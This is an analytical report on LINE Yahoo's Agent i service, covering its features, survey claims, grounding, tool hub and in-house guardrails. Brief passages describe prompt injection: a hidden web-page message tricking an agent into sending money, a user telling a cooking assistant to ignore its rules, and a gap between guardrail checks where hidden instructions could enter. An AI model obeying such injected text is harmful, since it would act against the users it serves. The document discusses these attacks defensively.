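# Agent i, LINE Yahoo's AI agent for consumers and businesses in Japan

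## What LINE Yahoo launched in April 2026, and why

Agent i is a free AI service that LINE Yahoo, one of Japan's largest internet companies, launched on 20 April 2026. People open it from the LINE messaging app or the Yahoo! JAPAN portal, ask about a purchase, a day out or the weather, and get an answer with suggestions. LINE Yahoo calls it an AI agent, meaning an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks towards a user's goal, such as searching, monitoring or booking. At launch, Agent i mostly answered questions, and the company had scheduled most of the features that carry out tasks for later.

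### The company and its two platforms

LINE Yahoo's legal name in English is LY Corporation. It was formed in October 2023, when Z Holdings, LINE Corporation and Yahoo Japan Corporation reorganised into one company, according to LY Corporation's *History*. Its revenue was about 2.04 trillion yen in the year to March 2026, according to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026).

Yahoo! JAPAN opened in April 1996 as a Japanese-language search service and is now a portal that combines search with news, weather and shopping. A predecessor company released LINE, a messaging app, in June 2011. According to a Kyodo report carried by KPL, *Line app users top 100 mil. in Japan* (2026), the operator expected demand for simple online messages to grow after a magnitude-9.0 earthquake that March devastated northeastern Japan and kept phone calls from getting through.

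LINE had 193 million monthly users worldwide at the end of March 2026, according to LY Corporation's *Business Development Outside of Japan*. Of these, 100 million were in Japan, or 81.3% of the population, and most of the rest were in Thailand and Taiwan. LY Corporation's *Corporate Information* gives a lower total of 181 million because it covers only LINE's four largest countries. OpenAI's *LY Corporation*, a customer story on its website, credits the company with "over 200 million global users". Some reports apply that total to Japan, which has only about 123 million people. For instance, the headline of Claw Times' *LINEYahoo Merges Two AI Assistants Into ‘Agent i’* gives the product's target as 200 million users across Japan's largest platforms.

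LINE Yahoo publishes a monthly figure of 102 million for Yahoo! JAPAN, but this counts browsers, so someone who uses both the app and the browser on one phone is counted twice. SoftBank, the telecoms company whose group includes LINE Yahoo, gives an average of 83 million monthly users for January to October 2025, which is probably closer to the number of people. These figures all measure how many people LINE Yahoo can show the Agent i icon to, not how many use the agent.

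### The assistants that came before

By April 2026, LINE Yahoo had been adding generative AI to LINE for more than two years. In January 2024 it opened LINE AI Q&A, a question board where an AI replied first and other users could add answers. On 22 February it launched LINE AI Assistant (LY Corporation, *‘LINE AI Assistant’ Brings AI Power to LINE Messenger*, 2024). The assistant was a LINE Official Account, the kind businesses use to message customers. Users added it to their contacts and chatted with it as they would with a friend. The free plan allowed five text replies a day. For 990 yen a month (500 yen until 20 March), subscribers got unlimited replies, internet search, and translation and summaries of files and images. The assistant ran on models from OpenAI and others. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o generated its text replies.

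The next products didn't require users to add a new contact. According to LY Corporation, in April 2025 the Yahoo! JAPAN app gained AI Assistant, for exploring a subject in conversation. LINE gained LINE AI, which answered questions and made images, and LINE AI Talk Suggestions, which helped people draft replies. The only usage figures come from the company. Travel Voice's *LINE Yahoo integrates communication windows into AI agents to support clients seamlessly* reports its count of 8.6 million daily users for AI Assistant and Talk Suggestions together. That is a respectable audience for a new feature, though the total combines people asking questions with people who wanted help wording a message.

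Agent i absorbed all three of the 2025 features. Previously, the Yahoo! JAPAN app and LINE had different assistants, each with its own name. After the merger, both apps opened the same service, which included specialist assistants for different subjects. People still reached the AI through apps they already had, because the launch product was a web service that opened inside them. They also still did their own buying and booking after reading the answer. A separate app came more than six months later. *LINEヤフー、「Agent i」iOSアプリ提供開始* (2026), from the Japanese mobile news site ケータイ Watch, reported the iPhone version on 10 November, with Android to follow.

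### What the launch contained

According to its launch release, LY Corporation placed an Agent i icon in each tab of LINE and another next to the search window on Yahoo! JAPAN. A notice to advertisers from LY Corporation (2025), which now covers Agent i, describes the same two entrances. The service is free to use, but the notice says that test advertisements may appear among the answers.

The icon gave access to seven Domain Agents, LINE Yahoo's name for the parts of Agent i that each specialise in one subject. Some were still in beta. The release names three of them: Shopping, Outings (which plans sightseeing trips) and Weather. Claw Times, a weak source repeating another outlet, gives the seven as shopping, travel planning, weather, cars, interpersonal advice, work tasks and recipes. The release supports part of that list, because it marks recipes and car selection as additions to existing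 agents.

LY Corporation promised that Agent i would be easy to use, give accurate information and suitable suggestions, and carry out tasks. Ease of use was the most complete at launch, since users could open the service with one tap and choose ready-made options instead of carefully wording a prompt (the instruction that a user types to an AI). For accurate information and suitable suggestions, the company pointed to three sources: data from its more than 100 services, a memory of each user, and information from the Official Accounts of more than a million companies and shops. Only the first was available at launch. Agent i could not yet carry out tasks, which is the ability that separates an agent from a chatbot, so its name initially described what the company intended it to become.

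According to the release, memory was due by June 2026, and a function for handling complex tasks on the user's behalf around the same time. New agents for finance and for digests of news comments were also due by June, as were additions to the recipe, events, car and shopping agents, and tools for shopping lists, product comparison and scheduling. For businesses, LINE OA AI Mode was to begin around summer and Agent i Biz in August. LINE Yahoo gave no date for reservations and purchases through Official Accounts, or for the follow-up afterwards.

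### The hearing of 17 July 2026

The fullest public account of the thinking behind the product comes from a government hearing held three months after the launch. The Consumer Commission, an advisory body in Japan's Cabinet Office, has an expert panel on AI and consumer problems, and on 17 July 2026 the panel devoted part of its sixth meeting to LINE Yahoo. The minutes are 内閣府消費者委員会's *消費者委員会 人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第6回） 議事録* (2026). The company sent the senior executive officer in charge of its AI agent business, Mitsunobu Yoshizawa. (The minutes have the name only in characters, 葭沢光伸, so the English form rests on the likeliest reading.)

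Kozuka chaired the panel's meeting. The first speaker, Kato, a panel member from Consumer Rights Japan, described what consumer organisations fear from AI agents. Kato gave five hypothetical cases, including one in which an agent switches a man's car insurance without asking him and another in which a hidden message on a web page tricks an agent into sending money to a stranger. The cases came from international discussions, and Kato said Japan's consumer advice centres were not yet receiving such complaints.

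Yoshizawa then presented Agent i for about 20 minutes and took questions. Kato asked what kept the recommendations neutral, and Tanaka asked about needs that users would not want the AI to guess. Otsuka asked how the service would make money and whether people might come to depend on it. Nomura raised the pressure that a tireless AI could put on shop staff. Magome, of the advertising agency Dentsu Digital, asked where the product information came from and who is responsible when it is wrong. Two absent members, Maruyama and Sakashita, sent written comments.

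Yoshizawa's statements there are still the company's own account, and nobody on the panel presented tests of Agent i to compare them with. They are better evidence than a press release, though, because a named executive was answering questions on the public record that the company had not written, and several times replied that LINE Yahoo had not yet decided or had not discussed the matter.

### Why the company built it

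In its launch release, LINE Yahoo talked about convenience. Yoshizawa was blunter before the panel, saying that the company's established business depends on keyword search and that AI is taking over the need search used to meet. Someone who gets a usable answer from a chatbot has less reason to search Yahoo! JAPAN. In the slides for the hearing, *LINEヤフーの提供するAI Agentの概要と方針*, Yoshizawa called this "disruptive innovation" in web search, described a rebuilt strategy as urgent, and named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among the companies already organising themselves around AI. Later in the session, Yoshizawa said that a company that fell behind might not survive.

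That makes Agent i largely a defensive product. The account is believable, because a company gains little by telling a government panel that its core business is under threat. But Yoshizawa gave the panel no figure for searches lost, so the size of the threat is hard to judge. LINE Yahoo also expected AI to increase its revenue. OpenAI reports that the company projected generative AI features would add 110 billion yen a year to sales in the medium to long term, a little over 5% of the company's latest annual revenue.

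The slides describe an expected move from search to dialogue to acting on the user's behalf. With search, someone who needs a rice cooker types in keywords, opens page after page and compares the products alone. In dialogue, the AI asks about budget and habits and helps put a vague wish into words. An agent finds and compares products itself, and in the company's full vision it also handles the purchase and any problems afterwards. In April, Agent i looked things up and compared them for the user but did not complete bookings or orders, so whether it was already an agent depends on whether the term requires that last step.

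Yoshizawa's other argument was about how few people use AI. LINE Yahoo surveyed 10,000 people aged 18 to 69 across Japan from 23 to 26 January 2026 and found that only 16% used generative AI as part of daily life. The company wants to reach the rest. Yoshizawa described the main target as people who would like to use AI as a handy agent but have not got the hang of it, which explains the emphasis on tapping over typing. According to the minutes, the company did not offer the agent for use at work inside companies and had no plans to, which seems inconsistent with the "work tasks" agent on Claw Times' list.

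If the sample of 10,000 were random, chance alone would move the 16% by less than one percentage point either way. The bigger uncertainties are how the company found its respondents and how each of them interpreted daily use. The result is good evidence that regular users were a minority in January, but it doesn't show that the other 84% want an agent or would choose Agent i. Yoshizawa guessed that the share had already reached 20% or 22% by July, and expected it to keep rising whatever LINE Yahoo did.

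The slides overstate the results of a smaller company survey from October 2025, which was meant to show that keyword search fails shoppers. Of 546 people who shopped online at least once a month, 27.11% had trouble finding a product that suited them and 22.34% could not settle on their own criteria. Yoshizawa added the two figures and told the panel that about half of users get stuck at this stage. But respondents could choose more than one answer, so anyone who chose both was counted twice, and the true share could be anywhere between 27% and 49%. Nearly 45% reported no particular trouble. Yoshizawa also said that eight in ten users had broken off or given up on a purchase. The exact figure was 82.76%, from a closer analysis of 290 people, and the slides do not show that this group is representative of online shoppers in general.

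## Domain Agents: one assistant divided by subject

LINE Yahoo tries to spare people the work of wording a prompt, mainly by dividing Agent i into Domain Agents for different subjects. Each has its own data, follow-up questions and answer layout.

### How a Domain Agent differs from a chatbot, a filter and an app

In its launch release, LY Corporation gives two sample requests, one about a new home appliance and one for a Kyoto sightseeing itinerary. In Agent i, the Shopping agent handles the first and the Outings agent handles the second. A general chatbot would take both in the same text box and usually answer both in paragraphs. If a user wanted an air conditioner, whether the chatbot asked about the size of the room would depend on the model and on how the user worded the question, while the designers of a Domain Agent can decide in advance whether it asks this.

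Domain Agents share one entrance and one login. A separate app for each subject could have its own data and screens, but people would have to find, install and learn every one. A search filter, such as the price and brand boxes beside a list of products, also narrows a choice, but its fields are fixed and the shopper has to know which ones matter. The Domain Agents stayed together when Agent i got its own iPhone app in November. According to the Japanese technology news site CoRRiENTE's *LINEヤフーのAIエージェント「Agent i」が独立アプリに。iPhoneやiPadから手軽に利用* (2026), the app contains the existing Domain Agents, and people sign in with either a LINE account or a Yahoo! JAPAN ID. Some functions work without signing in.

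The benefit of dividing the assistant by subject is clearest where LINE Yahoo already runs a service on that subject. The Weather agent draws on Yahoo! JAPAN Weather, while a general chatbot would have to search the web for a forecast. Layout also matters, because prices from several shops are easier to compare in a catalogue than in a paragraph.

The drawback of dividing an assistant by subject is that either the user or the software has to pick the right agent. The launch release doesn't explain how Agent i makes that choice. Many ordinary questions also involve more than one subject. A parent who asks what the children should wear to the beach on Saturday needs a forecast, some knowledge of the place and perhaps a shop. LINE Yahoo has addressed some of these cases with agents that combine subjects. One called Weather Outfits uses the forecast to suggest clothing. Another, released on 24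 September for fans of particular artists and characters, collects news, events, tickets and merchandise in one place. But each added agent also makes the list longer and the right agent harder to find.

According to the minutes of the July hearing, Yoshizawa told the panel that Agent i would cover restaurants, job listings, cars and property as well as shopping and outings. The company deliberately excludes some other subjects, so when someone raises a personal problem that the company considers too sensitive, the agent replies that it cannot answer.

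### From seven agents to forty

Agent i had seven Domain Agents in April and 25, including beta versions, by the end of July, according to paymentnavi's *LINE Yahoo Launches “Shopping Lens” Feature That Lets Users Search for Products* (2026). The newest three were Weather Outfits, Beauty & Health, and Zubatoku Navi, which is named after Yahoo! JAPAN's site for prize draws and offers. On 28 August, LINE Yahoo announced it would reach a cumulative 40 by October, according to CoRRiENTE's *LINEヤフーのAIエージェント「Agent i」8つのプロトタイプを公開。スクショ整理から予定管理、動画作成まで* (2026).

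LINE Yahoo did reach 40 agents, again including beta versions, but possibly after its October target. CoRRiENTE reported the total on 10 November without saying when the company reached it. The iPhone app, also planned for October, was not released until that day. That delay is only weak evidence that the agents were late too, because they may have been on a different schedule.

The company had also talked of developing agents at ten times its existing pace. At the August event it said a company-wide task force under its chief product officer, Jungho Shin, would start on 1 September and use AI to cut development time per agent to as little as a month and a half, which would double the speed. The rest of the tenfold increase would have to come from building about five times as many agents at once, or simpler ones.

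The totals do not yet show any such acceleration. LINE Yahoo added 18 agents in the 101 days to 30 July, or one every 5.6 days. The next 15 took at most 103 days, or one every 6.9 days. Even if the last of these, the fortieth overall, had appeared as early as 31 October, the average would have been one every 6.2 days. This is an early test, though, because an agent the task force began on 1 September could not have been ready before mid-October.

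The count is also a poor measure of what Agent i can do. Photo search was a much larger change for shoppers than Weather Outfits, but only Weather Outfits raised the total, because photo search was added to an existing agent. A cumulative total would still include any agent the company had since closed.

### The prototypes of August 2026

At the same event, LINE Yahoo showed eight prototypes, which it planned to release gradually from the current financial year. CoRRiENTE described them under seven names, probably because one name covers both videos made from chats and videos made from photo albums.

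Several of the agents start from what is already on the phone, without the user having to ask a question. The screenshot manager reads saved images. In the demonstration, it found two likely appointments among flight and immigration documents and offered to add them to the calendar. It also identified a pair of trainers from a picture and linked to shops selling them. A calendar prototype uses the details of a trip to work out what the traveller needs to do and buy beforehand. Both tools would carry information from one subject to another, so the user would not have to describe the same trip to three different agents.

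An alarm clock shows the day's appointments, when to leave home and what to wear for the weather. An information tracker follows a news story after the user has read the first report; the demonstration used a new film in the *Madoka Magica* anime series. The chat and album video prototypes turn old messages and photos into a video with captions and music, and a short-video maker produces something similar from a few pictures and a line of text. The last prototype guides people through websites. In the demonstration, it drew a frame around a button in Yahoo! Mail and added a bubble with an instruction to click there.

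The website guide fits the company's target users best. Someone who cannot find a button may not know its name either, so pointing to it on the screen should help more than written instructions. The event showed what LINE Yahoo wanted to build, but a prepared demonstration shows little about how often the screenshot manager misreads a date or the website guide points to the wrong button.

### The features promised for June

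In the launch release, LINE Yahoo set a nearer deadline, June 2026, for six new agents or additions to existing ones. It met that deadline for at least part of three of them. The recipe feature had arrived by 27 June, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフーのAIエージェント「Agent i」に新機能、冷蔵庫の食材画像からレシピを自動提案* (2026). The finance agent launched on 30 June, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、「Agent i」に「ファイナンス」エージェント追加 投資判断をサポート* (2026). Yoshizawa's slides give the same date for an addition to the Shopping agent.

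| Promised by June 2026 | What it was meant to do | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes from photos | Suggest meals from a photo of ingredients, or a home recipe from a photo of a dish | By 27 June for photos of ingredients |
| Finance | Show share price movements and help users find a time to trade | 30 June |
| News comment digest | Summarise readers' reactions to news articles | Unconfirmed |
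| Events | Find events by date and location and plan an outing around them | Unconfirmed |
| Car selection | Suggest models in conversation and show them in 360-degree images | Unconfirmed |
| Shopping | Learn users' tastes, suggest sets of products and help through chat | 30 June for sets |

Yoshizawa said in July that Agent i covered car selection, but this does not show whether the promised improvements to the car agent had been made, because that agent already existed. A scheduling feature for LINE, due at the same time as those improvements, came more than three months late. It appeared on 5 October in LINE Labs, where people can try new features early, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINE、AIが日程調整を代行する新機能「日程調整エージェント」 カレンダー連動で回答"提案"も* (2026).

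With the recipe agent, the user photographs the inside of the fridge, and the AI identifies the ingredients and proposes meals that use them. This saves typing a list and suits someone who has no particular dish in mind. The photo can't show hidden items or how old the food is, so the cook still has to check.

### How the shopping agent works

LINE Yahoo has explained the Shopping agent more fully than the others. At the hearing, Yoshizawa compared it to a good shop, where staff ask what the customer needs and a fishmonger points out the day's bargain.

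In Yoshizawa's first example, a user asks for an air conditioner recommendation. Agent i, acting as an assistant in a specialist shop, asks questions such as how large the room is and how much the user wants to spend. It then searches the product data for models that fit. Past purchases and clicks help decide which of them appear at the top. The question about room size helps buyers who don't know that a unit can be too weak to cool a room, since they would have no reason to include the size in a search.

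For someone who wants a rice cooker but doesn't know how to choose one, the agent offers criteria. The user can start from the heating method, the cooking settings, other features or a favourite maker. The AI generates these criteria from LINE Yahoo's data, and Yoshizawa described them as close to a common denominator, meaning that they should suit most buyers. They are less useful to people with less common needs. A blind customer, for example, might care most about spoken prompts, and would do better to ask for them in conversation if they aren't on the list.

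The agent can also bring up products that the user didn't mention. For example, a parent might say that a child wants to start playing football and ask for boots in size 22 centimetres. According to Yoshizawa, the agent can infer that the child is a beginner and ask whether the family already has shin guards and the socks that cover them. A shop assistant might ask the same question to be helpful or simply to sell more. Yoshizawa used this example to illustrate the design, and the panel did not see Agent i make the inference in a live conversation.

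The feature added on 30 June works without a request. Someone who opens the Shopping page to look around sees themed sets, such as affordable equipment for a first camping trip or products for keeping cool in summer. A fishing set shows a beginner what they need besides a rod, and users can swap items in and out. Yoshizawa compared the sets to seasonal displays in a supermarket. The sets could save a beginner a second trip to the shop, but like those displays they also encourage unplanned purchases.

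LINE Yahoo added Shopping Lens on 30 July, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、Agent iに「ショッピングレンズ」追加 写真で商品検索や価格比較* (2026). It is for people who can see what they want but don't know what it is called. They photograph the object or choose a saved picture, and the AI looks for the same product or similar ones. paymentnavi reports that the results form a catalogue with one entry per product, listing the shops that sell it and their prices. Follow-up questions narrow the list. At launch the feature covered home appliances, furniture and home decoration, clothes and general merchandise.

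A photo doesn't help someone who has a problem but no product in mind. One respondent to the company's survey wanted something to keep a cat calm while its claws were cut, but never worked out what to buy. The shop-assistant conversation suits that person better, if the agent can connect the problem to a product.

### What the shopping survey supports

LINE Yahoo used that October 2025 survey to justify the Shopping agent's design. Yoshizawa said about half of users get stuck when looking for a product, a figure reached by adding two answers that the same person could give, so the true share could be as low as 27%. Yoshizawa's slides also include the raw counts, which allow further analysis.

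Out of 546 regular online shoppers, the company added the 148 who had difficulty finding a suitable product to the 122 who could not decide on their own criteria:

(148 + 122) ÷ 546 = 270 ÷ 546 = 49.45%

The remaining counts show that some respondents gave more than one answer. The company made a second group, people with vague needs, by combining three other answers: 54 people wanted to buy something as a diversion but had no ideas, 35 had a problem but didn't know what would solve it, and 19 didn't know what they needed for an occasion. The two groups together contain 378 answers, but only 302 of the 546 respondents could have given them, because the other 244 reported no particular trouble. At least 76 of the answers must therefore come from people the company had already counted.

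The number of those overlaps between the two answers behind the 49.45% is unknown. If the two answers were unrelated among the 302 people with some difficulty, about 60 people would have given both (148 × 122 ÷ 302), and about 210 people, or 38%, would have given at least one. This is only an illustration, and LINE Yahoo could calculate the exact figure from the individual responses.

The claim that eight in ten users had given up on a purchase rests on the follow-up group of 290, of whom about 164 had done so several times and 76 once:

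(164 + 76) ÷ 290 = 240 ÷ 290 = 82.76%

If the 290 all came from the 546 regular shoppers, the 240 who gave up on a purchase make up at least 44% of that group. The true share is probably higher, but it could be well below 82.76%. The follow-up group is close in size to the 302 people who had reported some difficulty. If the company mainly questioned those people, a high rate of abandoned purchases would be expected.

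Another follow-up question is more useful for judging the design because each person named only their biggest difficulty. The most common answer, from 71 people, was not knowing whether a price was fair. Another 66 had too much information or could not tell products apart, and 49 lacked confidence in their choice. The shop-assistant questions and suggested criteria most directly address three less common difficulties: 24 people could not put what they wanted into words, 13 didn't know where to start and 12 could not rank their requirements. Together, these three groups make up 49 people, or 17% of the total.

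On this evidence, comparing products and prices should help more people than clarifying a vague wish. Shopping Lens, which lists shops and prices, may therefore meet a more common need than the conversation Yoshizawa presented first. The themed sets have the weakest support in the survey. Only 54 of the 546 regular shoppers (just under 10%) said they wanted to buy something as a diversion but had no idea what to buy.

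It is also unclear whom the survey represents. It ran for less than 15 hours, from the morning of 24 October until just after midnight. The slides call it a 社内アンケート調査, which can mean a survey the company ran itself or a survey of its staff. Yoshizawa referred to the respondents as users, so the first meaning is more likely. The survey took place six months before the launch, so it can show what people found difficult but not whether Agent i made it easier.

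### Finance, where help with choosing becomes advice

Helping someone choose shares is harder than helping them choose an air conditioner, even if the agent follows the same steps of asking about the budget, offering some criteria and comparing the options. Specifications are a fairly reliable guide to how an air conditioner will perform, but nobody can work out from data what a share will be worth next month. A bad recommendation can also cost an investor far more than the price of an appliance.

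In the launch release, LY Corporation promised a finance agent that would show share price movements instantly and help users identify the "best time to trade". A chart of past prices leaves the interpretation to the user, but identifying a good time to buy or sell requires a forecast, and a forecast fitted to one person's savings comes close to what a financial adviser provides. When the agent came out, ケータイ Watch described it in a headline as support for investment decisions, which could mean either function.

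The method that works for shopping makes this harder. An agent that asked about a user's age, savings and ability to bear losses could give a more suitable answer, but it would act much more like an adviser. If it asked nothing, it would stay closer to a page of market news, but it would show the same chart to a pensioner whose savings are all in one company's shares and to a student with 10,000 yen to spare.

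According to the minutes, Kato had put a related case to the panel. A woman saving for a flat tells an AI agent that she wants 10 million yen within five years and enough money set aside for emergencies. The agent studies her income, spending and accounts, then suggests opening a high-interest account at another bank and applying for a cashback credit card. Kato asked whether such an agent should have to meet the same regulatory requirements as a human adviser, and whether AI services should be allowed to carry recommendation-style advertising for financial products at all.

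Kato's hypothetical agent does more than the one LINE Yahoo described, which follows share prices but does not examine household accounts. The question of regulation still applies to any version that tells a particular user when to trade. In written comments, Sakashita also listed AI and financial transactions among the subjects the panel should discuss.

LINE Yahoo's general position, according to Yoshizawa's slides, is that the AI doesn't decide and that consumers make a choice they are satisfied with. This addresses the danger of an agent trading without permission, but not the danger of bad advice. People who consult a human adviser also make the final decision themselves, and Kato's question was whether an AI should have to meet the same standards as a human adviser. The finance agent had been available for 17 days when Yoshizawa appeared before the panel, but no member asked about it.

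## How answers are grounded, checked and limited

People who choose shares or air conditioners themselves still depend on the facts that Agent i gives them. A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training, so it can give an old price or invent a shop's opening hours. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. Grounding makes them less likely. The software retrieves relevant data or web pages and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from that material. The answer can still be wrong if the data is wrong, the search misses the right page or the model misstates the material.

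### From question to answer

At the July hearing, Magome asked how Agent i selects accurate product information. According to the minutes, Yoshizawa replied that it searches LINE Yahoo's own databases first and uses web search results when the databases don't contain enough information.

A user might ask whether a particular washing machine will fit a 60-centimetre-wide space and whether it is quiet enough to run at night. The width should be in the shopping database, which includes product data supplied by competing services as well as data from Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping. Yoshizawa did not name the competitors, but described the range as roughly the first four shopping services that come to mind for people in Japan.

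If no shop has entered a noise level, Agent i searches the web, a step Yoshizawa called web grounding. LINE Yahoo's search ranks recent, first-hand and reliable pages higher, so the manufacturer's manual should appear above an old blog post. The answer cites the page, so the user can open the manual and check the figure. Kato had told the panel that in a 2024 study by Consumers International, a worldwide federation of consumer groups, chatbots clearly cited their sources only about half the time. Yoshizawa gave no comparable figure for Agent i.

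Agent i launched without information from LINE Official Accounts, and adding it was still only planned in July. Yoshizawa's slides give opening hours and product details as examples of this information. A restaurant's own notice of its holiday hours should be more accurate than a copy on another site, if the restaurant keeps it up to date.

### The tool hub and the models

LINE Yahoo presented the engineering behind its agents on 29 June 2026 at Tech-Verse, its technology conference. Park Euivin, the chief technology officer, gave the keynote, according to LY Corporation's *Tech-Verse 2026* (2026). The slides, LY Corporation's *Tech-Verse 2026_Keynote* (2026), show a hub that links agents to internal and external tools. The hub uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications find and call available tools. Connecting 40 agents to 100 services could take up to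 4,000 separate connections without a shared standard, but only 140 adaptations with one, because engineers adapt each agent and service once.

Minhyeok Park and Inbae Kang, two engineers who work on the hub, explained it at the same conference in *The Path Paved by Flava MCP Hub* (2026). They said teams across the company had been building their own MCP servers, the programs that offer a tool to an AI. Each team handled logins differently, and nobody could see how people were using the tools overall. Now a program called a connector logs in on behalf of the AI application and sends its request to a gateway. The gateway checks permissions and applies the company's rules before passing the request to the tool, and a monitoring system records every call.

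For the washing machine, an agent using the hub would send the model number to a product search tool and get the width back. The hub controls which tools the agent can call, but it would pass on the width without checking that it is correct.

Park and Kang demonstrated a working version of the hub by looking up software on the company's servers and searching internal documents for an event schedule. They had replaced the open-source gateway they started with, partly because it ran out of memory. They still planned to turn existing services into MCP tools automatically and to let an application exchange one login token for access to several tools. Both demonstrations were tasks for staff. The keynote presents the hub as part of the technology for agents, but neither set of slides shows which Domain Agents use it.

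In the keynote, LINE Yahoo also plans to send difficult tasks to an outside provider's model, tasks specific to one agent to a local model (presumably one that it runs itself), and privacy-sensitive tasks to a model on the user's device. The company presents this as a way to control costs. A small model can copy a product's width from its record well enough, and it costs less than a large outside model.

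Handling a private task on the phone improves privacy because the text doesn't have to leave the device. But a program must first recognise that the task is private, and if that program runs on a server, the text has already left the phone. The slides also include no rule for tasks that are both difficult and private, such as a question about a divorce settlement.

It is unclear how much of this plan Agent i uses. In June, Agent i was a web service, which makes an on-device model less likely at that stage. LINE Yahoo could put one in the iPhone app that ケータイ Watch reported in November, but the app's release doesn't show that the company has.

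LINE Yahoo hasn't confirmed which suppliers' models Agent i uses. LY Corporation's *Responsible AI Initiatives* names OpenAI and Google among the suppliers whose models its staff can use. The same page says LINE AI, which Agent i absorbed, uses services "such as those from OpenAI". OpenAI says Yahoo! JAPAN Search used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to summarise reviews and draft travel plans, but its list of uses dates from December 2024, 16 months before Agent i's launch. This evidence makes OpenAI a likely supplier, but LINE Yahoo deliberately works with several suppliers and can change them without telling users. The choice matters to users because an outside supplier receives whatever LINE Yahoo doesn't first remove from their questions.

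### The five guardrails

A guardrail is a check that blocks or alters unsafe, private or off-topic input or output. The keynote lists five guardrails that LINE Yahoo built in-house: prompt injection, personal data masking, harmful content detection, off-topic detection and information classification.

LINE Yahoo's engineers prefer to run such checks as separate programs, before and after the main model, rather than put the rules in the system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. *Safety is a given, cost savings are a bonus*, a post on the company's engineering blog, explains what can go wrong with putting the rules there. In one study it cites, safety instructions made models refuse more harmless questions as well as more harmful ones. If the model belongs to an outside supplier, an instruction to hide personal data also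 comes too late, because the supplier has already received the data. A separate filter can mask the data on LINE Yahoo's own servers first.

The company has published error rates for four of the five guardrails, along with results for a hallucination detector, in *Beyond Intelligence to Safety* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a talk given on the same day as the keynote. Precision is the share of flagged items that the guardrail was right to flag, and recall is the share of real cases that it caught. The last column below is calculated from recall, assuming that each guardrail tries to detect the unwanted case.

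| Guardrail | Precision | Recall | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Personal data masking | 84.7% | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| Harmful content | 93.8% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Off-topic requests | 92.8% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Information classification | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Hallucination detection (not among the keynote's five) | 98.1% | 94.9% | 5.1% |

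Kim and colleagues do not present these test results as measurements of live Agent i conversations. They also don't give the proportion of harmless messages in each test, which strongly affects false alarms. If half the messages in the prompt injection test were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the harmless ones. In everyday use, perhaps one message in 1,000 is an attack. Out of those 1,000 messages, the same detector would flag about 46 harmless ones and, usually, the attack.

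The blog's example of prompt injection is a user telling a cooking assistant to ignore its rules and talk only about cats. To improve the detector, Kim and colleagues use AI agents that write artificial attacks, run them and study the mistakes. This should work well on attacks that resemble the artificial ones. New kinds are harder to detect, and LY Corporation acknowledges in the post that attackers keep adapting.

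Grounding answers on web pages also exposes an agent to instructions hidden in those pages, which are more dangerous if the agent can make payments. The diagram in the talk shows one check on the user's message and another on the finished answer, and a hidden instruction would enter between them. LINE Yahoo may scan retrieved pages as well, though the diagram doesn't include that step. In a written question to the July hearing, Maruyama asked whether the company had measures against false information on the web and attacks aimed at agents. According to the minutes, Yoshizawa talked about balancing speed with caution and named no specific measure.

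The personal data filter looks for names, numbers and other identifying details in several languages and hides them. The developers trained it partly on text that looks like personal data but isn't. A product code that resembles a phone number would be an example. The filter misses about one in seven real items of personal data. Descriptions are probably harder to catch than numbers, since "the only dentist in our village" can identify someone without a name. Masking can also make an answer less useful. For example, an agent can't plan a route from an address that the filter has hidden.

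**Harmful content.** LINE Yahoo built its own training data for this check because cultures differ in what they find acceptable. The labels reflect both how harmful a text is and whether someone could act on it. The main difficulty is that harm depends on context. A question about which medicines are dangerous together might come from a careful parent or from someone planning to hurt a person. *chakoshi Fine*, a study by 新井, 松井 and colleagues from the telecoms company NTT Docomo Business, argues that fixed criteria struggle because the same text can be a risk in one setting and not in another. It also warns that excessive blocking gets in the way of work. The company's own product uses separate checks for separate risks, much like LINE Yahoo's. In a trial with simulated office tasks, the study found no statistical difference in correct answers between the group using the product and a comparison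 group. That is encouraging for the general design, but the trial did not test LINE Yahoo's system.

**Off-topic requests.** Whether a request is off-topic depends on the service. Kim and colleagues give the example of "Should I buy this stock?", which is on-topic for a robo-investing service but not for a bank's customer support chat. One model covers every service, using each service's system prompt to determine its limits. Those prompts rarely list forbidden topics or ordinary messages such as greetings, so the model can let political messages through and block a greeting.

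The team added realistic examples to the prompt, which raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on 900 test cases in Japanese, Korean and Thai. An abstract instruction to stay within the service's scope had not improved accuracy. The gain may be smaller on new questions, because the method repeatedly rewrites the prompt to raise its score on a set of test cases, apparently the same 900. This guardrail also has the highest miss rate in the table. Staying within scope is hard to judge in Agent i, because a conversation can reasonably move from the weather to clothes to a shop.

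**Information classification.** The keynote names this guardrail but gives no description or error rate, so there is no way to judge it. It may sort information by how confidential it is.

Kim and colleagues put hallucination detection fifth instead. It is the most directly relevant to grounding, though LINE Yahoo hasn't said whether Agent i uses it. The detector searches the source documents for evidence, both by exact keywords and by meaning. Searching by meaning can find a passage about returning payment when the customer asked about a refund, while exact keywords prevent order A23 from being confused with order A32. A small model then classifies the evidence as supporting the answer, contradicting it or inconclusive.

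The same correct statement scored 0.85 for support against a 36-word passage but 0.02 against a 242-word page containing that passage, so the team switched to using single sentences as evidence. In very small before-and-after tests, Japanese cases went from four correct out of five to five out of five, and English cases from five out of eight to 12 out of 12. The detector also can't detect errors in the source. If the manual misprints the washing machine's noise level, an answer that repeats the misprint passes.

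### Emotional dependence

Relationship advice was probably one of the first seven Domain Agents. It is fifth in the keynote's list of agents, and the first seven subjects in that list match Claw Times' list of the launch agents, in the same order. In its launch release, *An AI that supports everyday life is now available*, LY Corporation also announced a "Mood Analysis" feature for LINE, which would study a user's past messages with friends and suggest what to talk about. This could help a shy person start a conversation, but it could also leave them unsure what to write without it.

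Otsuka asked Yoshizawa how the company would stop people from consulting the AI so much that their real relationships suffered. According to the minutes, Yoshizawa said that instructions in the prompt limit excessive empathy and excessive agreement with the user. Agent i also declines some sensitive personal problems, and the company has adjusted it so that it doesn't try to answer everything and prolong the conversation.

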